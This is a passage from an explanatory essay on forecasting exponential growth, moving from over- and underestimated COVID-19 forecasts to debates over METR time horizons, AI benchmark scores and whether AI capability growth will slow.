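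The Dutch statistician Casper Albers (2020) points out in *Coronastatistiek* that an exponential model overestimates how fast the virus spreads even in the opening phase, because people's contacts overlap. For example, a man who catches the virus from his wife cannot infect her.

The doubling time can shorten too. In *‘Going Viral’*, Wambach recalls Chancellor Angela Merkel observing in September 2020 that daily infections in Germany had doubled each month. Merkel warned that at this pace they would reach 19,200 by Christmas, but Germany passed that number in early November. Later the virus itself changed. Yates (2021) reports in *The dangers of allowing exponential growth* that British laboratories identified two cases of the delta variant on 20 March 2021 and 735 by 1 May, when it made up 12% of the cases they sequenced. By July it made up 99%.

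### Forecasts that came out too high

Forecasters who have learned from the lily pad puzzle not to underestimate exponential growth can overestimate it instead. *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) collects examples. When infections were doubling nearly every three days, New York's governor warned that the state might need 140,000 hospital beds and 40,000 intensive care units. When the number of intensive care patients first fell, in April, the state had 4,908 of them and 18,569 hospital patients in total. A Massachusetts General Hospital model predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but there were 896.

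Ioannidis and colleagues blamed poor early data, models in which everyone mixes equally with everyone else, and the sensitivity of exponential formulas to small errors. In the Swiss students' imaginary country, for example, there would be about 176,000 cases after a month instead of a million if infections doubled every four days instead of every three.

The usual defence of a failed forecast is that the warning changed the outcome. CEBM calculated that, at the March growth rate, four more doublings would have brought more COVID-19 admissions than the NHS had beds, and said this did not happen because the UK took action. If a forecast describes what will happen if nobody acts, a different outcome after people act does not prove it wrong. This defence may apply to New York's forecast, since the state had ordered people to stay at home on 22 March.

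Changes in behaviour cannot explain every missed forecast. One model projected that Tennessee would need 15,500 hospital beds, but its makers cut the figure to 1,232 within days. Tennesseans can't have changed their behaviour that much so quickly, so most of the error must have been in the model or its data. Georgia is harder to judge because people may have stayed cautious after the reopening. Still, the forecast was about what would follow reopening, and it was too high by a factor of 25. If defenders count every missed forecast as a successful warning, no result could show that a model was wrong. Forecasters can avoid this by stating in advance how much contact they assume, so that others can check the assumption separately.

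Ioannidis and colleagues accepted that a frightening forecast might improve hygiene, and that governments may legitimately act on extreme forecasts when they know little about a new disease. But they doubted that broad lockdowns had prevented nearly as many deaths as modellers claimed. In Imperial College's model, measures cut British deaths about 25-fold, from 510,000 to 20,000, whereas evidence from American cities in the 1918 influenza pandemic suggested a reduction of 10% to 20%. They considered the 1918 evidence weak too.

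## Forecasting AI capabilities

Kurzweil (2005) uses the lily pond as a warning about computers in *The Singularity Is Near*. A lake owner stays at home to protect his fish from lily pads, which double every few days. For months he sees only tiny patches, and with less than 1% of the lake covered, he decides it is safe to take his family on holiday. When he returns a few weeks later, the pads have doubled seven times, covering the lake and killing the fish.

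In *The Limits to Growth*, the pond's owner chooses to wait until the lilies cover half the pond. In Kurzweil's version, the owner keeps looking, sees no change and concludes that nothing is happening. Kurzweil thought people made the same mistake about computer chess. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, scorned chess computers in 1992 and lost to one five years later. Kurzweil attributed this to computer power doubling every year, a 32-fold increase over five years. A match also makes steady growth look abrupt, because a small improvement can turn a program that usually loses to the champion into one that usually wins.

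In 2013 the journalist Kevin Drum made a similar point in Mother Jones with an empty Lake Michigan. Someone pours in one fluid ounce of water in 1940 and doubles the amount added every 18 months. By 2010 there are only a few inches of water here and there, but by 2025 the lake is full. Drum chose Lake Michigan because its volume in fluid ounces is about the number of calculations per second that he attributed to the human brain. The example is therefore a forecast of computing power, and forecasting what computers will be able to do also requires assumptions about software.

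In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, compared AI with early COVID-19. He wrote that politicians and commentators had treated the pandemic as a remote possibility long after the growth in cases made its scale predictable. Now, he said, people saw AI make programming mistakes and concluded that it would never match humans, although AI that could program at all had been science fiction a few years earlier. He thought it would be very surprising if years of steady improvement suddenly stopped. Exponential growth in COVID-19 cases did stop, largely because people changed their behaviour to stop it, whereas AI companies are mostly trying to keep their growth going.

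### METR's time horizons

Schrittwieser relied heavily on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI model attempt each task six times, fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

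A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and AI is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. The model has an even chance of success on average across such tasks, but its chance varies from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

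In March 2025 METR reported that the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026 growth was faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At the old rate, 50 minutes would have grown to only about six hours in those 20 months.

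The research group Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI ability sped up around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. The evidence comes mainly from programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. Progress on abilities that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

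### Why a fixed test seems to jump

A time horizon can grow without any obvious limit, but a score on an ordinary test cannot pass 100%. The same steady doubling therefore looks different on a test. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, write out the curve that METR fits, which amounts to:

odds of success = (time horizon / task length)^β

The exponent β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the odds of success on a given task double whenever the horizon doubles, just as the ratio of covered to open water doubles each day in the logistic pond.

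On a test made up entirely of eight-hour tasks, a model with a half-hour horizon has odds of 1 to 16 and passes about 6%. Models with horizons of one, two, four and eight hours pass 11%, 20%, 33% and 50%. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the score climbs from 6% to 50% in about 14 months. The six doublings before that took almost two years and raised the score from 0.1% to 6%, which most people would hardly have noticed. If β is 2, the same climb from 6% to 50% takes only two doublings, or about seven months. Scores rise more gradually on a test with tasks of many different lengths, because models master the short ones first.

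Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen about this fast. The benchmark measures how often judges rate AI agents' work on real freelance projects at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

If growth between those two scores was exponential, the score doubled about every three months and would reach 100% in about four more months, around March 2027. A logistic curve through the same scores reaches only about two-thirds by then, and 90% about ten months after the second score. An S-curve that levels off at 60% also fits both scores exactly, and progress might level off like this if the remaining projects need something that AI agents lack. Two scores are too few to show which curve is right. The exponential curve must fail by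 the spring, because no score can exceed 100%, but either of the other two could still be right.

Anthropic's table also gives about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September 2026. Both curves are higher that month, between 25% and 31%. Scores jump when a new model comes out, so a curve through any two scores depends heavily on which two someone picks.

### Has growth begun to slow?

In February 2026 Ge and colleagues argued that METR's own data fitted an S-curve as plausibly as an exponential one. They fitted the curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. A logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the fitted curve implies a limit of no more than about five hours.

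Ge and colleagues wrote that the data alone could not rule out either kind of growth, and that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were. Their argument for a slowdown rests on a model in which a system's ability is its basic ability multiplied by its reasoning skill, and each factor follows its own S-curve. As one levels off, the other takes over, so the product keeps growing almost exponentially. They proved that a chain of such technologies behaves this way until the last one passes its inflection point, after which growth levels off. In this model, exponential growth in AI continues only if researchers keep finding new breakthroughs.

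The fitted curve failed eleven days after the date on the preprint, when METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the model's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the lower bound is above the limit the curve implied.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) used the paper as his prime example of a common error, which is to assume that exponential growth is about to slow because it must slow eventually. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, but the rates kept falling. Year after year, energy forecasters expected the growth of solar power to level off, and it did not. METR avoids S-curves because small differences in early data can lead to very different estimates of the limit, as with the lilies on day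 3.

Alexander thought the best way to predict a slowdown was to understand what drives the growth, as epidemiologists do when they estimate how many people can still catch a disease. For a trend that nobody understands, he suggested Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In the version he used, the chance that a trend that has lasted *a* years will end within the next *s* years is *s*/(*a* + *s*). He dated the AI trend from 2019, so *a* was seven and the chance that it would end within two years was 2/9, or 22%.

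That figure depends on when we start counting the trend's age. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, and the doubling time shortened in about 2024. Counting from then, the trend's age, *a*, is about two years, and the chance of another change within two years rises to 50%. That change could be another speed-up rather than a slowdown.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Alexander describes how propeller planes, jets and ramjets each raised the airspeed record until they reached their limits. The record then stayed at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next technology. Ge and colleagues model AI in much the same way, but they and Alexander disagree about whether to expect the next breakthrough to arrive in time. Horizons kept doubling through November 2026, so the evidence so far favours Alexander, though it cannot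 show how many breakthroughs are left.

AI could also shorten its own doubling time by doing more of the research that improves it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether this could keep accelerating progress with no extra computer hardware or human researchers. It can if the range of research tasks AI can do and the amount of research it produces with a given amount of computing power both improve fast enough. In the model, each needs a rate of return above 1, meaning that every doubling of cumulative research effort brings enough improvement for the next doubling to take less time. Tadepalli's central estimates were 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07, barely over the threshold, for the output. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations.

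### What a doubling measures

A time horizon is harder to interpret than the lilies' area, where two square metres are twice as much as one. When the longest measured horizon rose from five hours to 12, it gained more hours than in all previous years combined, as happens whenever a quantity more than doubles. This does not mean that the latest model was a bigger advance than all the progress before it.

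The same proportional increase in an AI's time horizon may not always represent the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute the exponential growth in horizons, but warned that the relationship between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI might change again for tasks longer than those METR has tested.

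The times humans need for the tasks are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted under a pseudonym, found that a systematic error in these times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 2.3-fold error in the horizons would shift the forecast date for AI reaching a given level by only about four months.

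The gap between METR's tasks and ordinary work may be much larger. METR notes that its tasks are clearly specified and easy to score, and that its horizons describe what a new employee or freelancer could do, rather than someone who knows the job. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their internal work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

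A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the gap stays constant, performance on real work would trail the benchmark by about 18 months at the current rate. If the gap is growing, performance on real work is improving more slowly than performance on the benchmark. Naam reports that the gap grew between June and October 2026. However, his benchmark figures were converted from another index, not measured directly by METR, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. These problems could account for part of the gap.

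METR's own newer tests support the same conclusion. When it asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Even an accurate forecast of what AI can do may be a poor forecast of its effects. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that human and organizational change will determine how quickly those effects arrive. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But a hospital, for example, might take years to reorganize its work around a model that a newer one surpasses within months. If they are right, extending METR's curve will tend to predict these effects too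 early, even if it predicts the next model's score well.

### Were forecasters surprised?

Some AI forecasters have been surprised by rapid progress, like the lake owner in Kurzweil's parable. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions, which it later scored, from AI experts and from superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Both groups had also underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. It is unclear from their forecasts whether they had extended a straight line or had expected an exponential trend to hit an obstacle.

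Forecasters who extended the exponential trend have a more mixed record. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The longest was then about five hours, and the old doubling time implied slightly less than 20 by year's end. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours. By late November, METR's highest figure was 27 hours. Her January forecast now looks close and her revised guess too high, though METR had switched to harder tasks and the year was not over.

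Neither forecast shows exponential growth bias, since Cotra assumed exponential growth both times, but the doubling time was hard to estimate. Ryan Greenblatt also misjudged it, in the other direction, as he described in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had thought it plausible that horizons would reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 managed little more than two. The doubling time had shortened that year from about 185 days to 135, which was not nearly enough to reach eight hours. Schrittwieser, by contrast, predicted that models could work through a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon passed eight hours that February.

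Kurzweil's predictions were also sometimes too early. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil gave this as an example of linear thinking. He replied that researchers had already achieved this in mice by blocking a gene, and that the drugs would be available in five to ten years. Ten years after his book came out, no such drug was on sale.
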